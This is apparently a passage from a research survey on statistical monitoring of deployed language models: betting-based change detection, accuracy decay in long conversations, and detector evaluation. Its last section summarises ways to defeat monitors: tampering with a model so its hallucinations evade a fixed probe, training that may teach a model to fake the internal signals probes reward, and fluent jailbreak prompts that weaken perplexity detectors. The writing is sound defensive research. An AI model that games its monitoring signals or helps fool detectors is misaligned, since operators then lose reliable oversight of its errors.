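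The operator may check the wealth at any time because no choice of when to stop can make a fair game profitable on average. Suppose that, without a change, the wealth had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would then expect to finish with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game that starts at 1. The chance is therefore at most 5%, however often the operator checks.

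A change may come after months of normal operation, and by then the monitor has lost most of its wealth. Zhou and colleagues therefore start a new game at every observation and add up the wealth from all the games. This gives the same formula as the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, with the betting multiplier in place of the likelihood ratio, and the same guarantee on the average run length to false alarm.

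The monitor can also adjust its bet using past observations, as long as it sets each bet before the next one arrives. In one version, a language model generates yes-or-no questions about what may have changed. Zhou and colleagues tested this on restaurant reviews in which the share mentioning atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The monitor learned to use a question about atmosphere and detected the change faster than monitors with a fixed measure.

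The guarantee is exact only if the normal share is known. If the true share is 10% but the estimate from the calibration set is 7%, the monitor's expected wealth grows by 6% per answer even though nothing has changed. Zhou and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds as the calibration set grows, and in their tests 30 examples were enough.

They also monitored clinical notes drafted by an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco, together with the clinicians' edits. Monitors that adapted their bets detected a known model update much faster than those with fixed bets. After the update, clinicians had to restructure notes or remove irrelevant material less often, so the detected change seems to have been an improvement. Like the monitor based on scores alone, this kind of monitor can detect a change, but people have to judge whether it is harmful.

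### Long conversations

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested whether a monitor could detect that a model was losing track of a conversation. In each 100-turn dialogue, the model had to track something that changed every turn, such as the stock in several warehouses, and answer a question about it. A program calculated the right answers.

For all three models tested, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder. When the system replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy over the whole dialogue was 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

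Signals that can be computed without knowing the right answer gave little warning. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity of its repeated responses rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Agreement among its final answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but mostly after accuracy had collapsed. A model with the wrong stock figure can reason from that figure consistently, so a detector that relies on disagreement may miss more errors as the conversation continues.

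A monitor also needs a period of normal behaviour for comparison, and these conversations had none. Accuracy began to fall at the first turn, so a baseline taken from the first 20 or 30 turns would have included part of the decline.

Şenol therefore also tested monitors on the dialogues with correct summaries, where accuracy held up until the questions became harder at scheduled points. Rules developed on GPT-4o-mini failed on Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma, even though it monitored accuracy directly, which a deployed system can't do. A rule based on the coherence of the model's reasoning raised alarms in 11 of the changing dialogues with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but also in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues in which difficulty never changed.

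The missing reference period can't explain these failures, because the summaries had removed the early decline. Part of the problem was that the CUSUM couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, and some changes came at turn 34. Şenol afterwards designed a version without this restriction. It caught 14 and 15 of the 18 changing dialogues, but with Llama it also raised alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanging ones.

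One conversation also contains little evidence. Şenol calculates that a single check of 20 answers, with a 5% false-alarm rate, has at least an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% accuracy only if the fall is 24 percentage points or more. Pooling six conversations lowers this minimum to 10 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to 5. In a small test with groups of six conversations, a CUSUM detected all the scheduled changes, but it also raised an alarm in one of the four groups without a change.

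Şenol didn't test token entropy, semantic entropy or probes on hidden states, which might give better warning. The models tested are also well behind current ones. A stronger open model, Gemma 4 31B, was too accurate for the study even on the hardest questions, so the early collapse may not occur in newer systems on tasks like these.

### Deliberate attempts to mislead a detector

Someone can also make a detector fail deliberately. *CORVUS* (2026) reports that a person who can modify a model can make its hallucinated answers look normal to a fixed detector without changing the text. This matters to an operator who downloads a model that someone else has altered. Running the text through a separate, trusted model and probing that model instead should avoid the problem, since the alteration affects only the first model's internal signals.

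Training can create a similar risk without bad intent. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a training system in which probes detect hallucinated names and grade the model's attempts to correct or retract them. A model trained on these grades could learn either to make true statements or to produce the internal signals that the probes reward. The developer can tell which it has learned only by using labels that don't come from the probes, and should recalibrate any detector that uses the same signals.

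Users can affect a detector through their prompts alone. Simhi and colleagues show that a harmless change of wording can lead a model to give a confident wrong answer to a question it normally gets right. For deliberate attacks, most of the direct evidence concerns harmful requests. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, found that fluent jailbreak prompts weaken detectors based on perplexity, and that adding up evidence from entropy works better. They did not measure how well such prompts could hide hallucinations.

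Using several signals may make a detector harder to mislead. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang et al., 2026) reports that a combination of entropy, uncertainty and geometric features resisted attacks better than any one of them. But a conformal guarantee doesn't cover an attacker's prompts, because they aren't random draws from the traffic used for calibration. A detector that misses 5% of ordinary hallucinations could miss every one an attacker produces, since the attacker can keep reusing a prompt that works.
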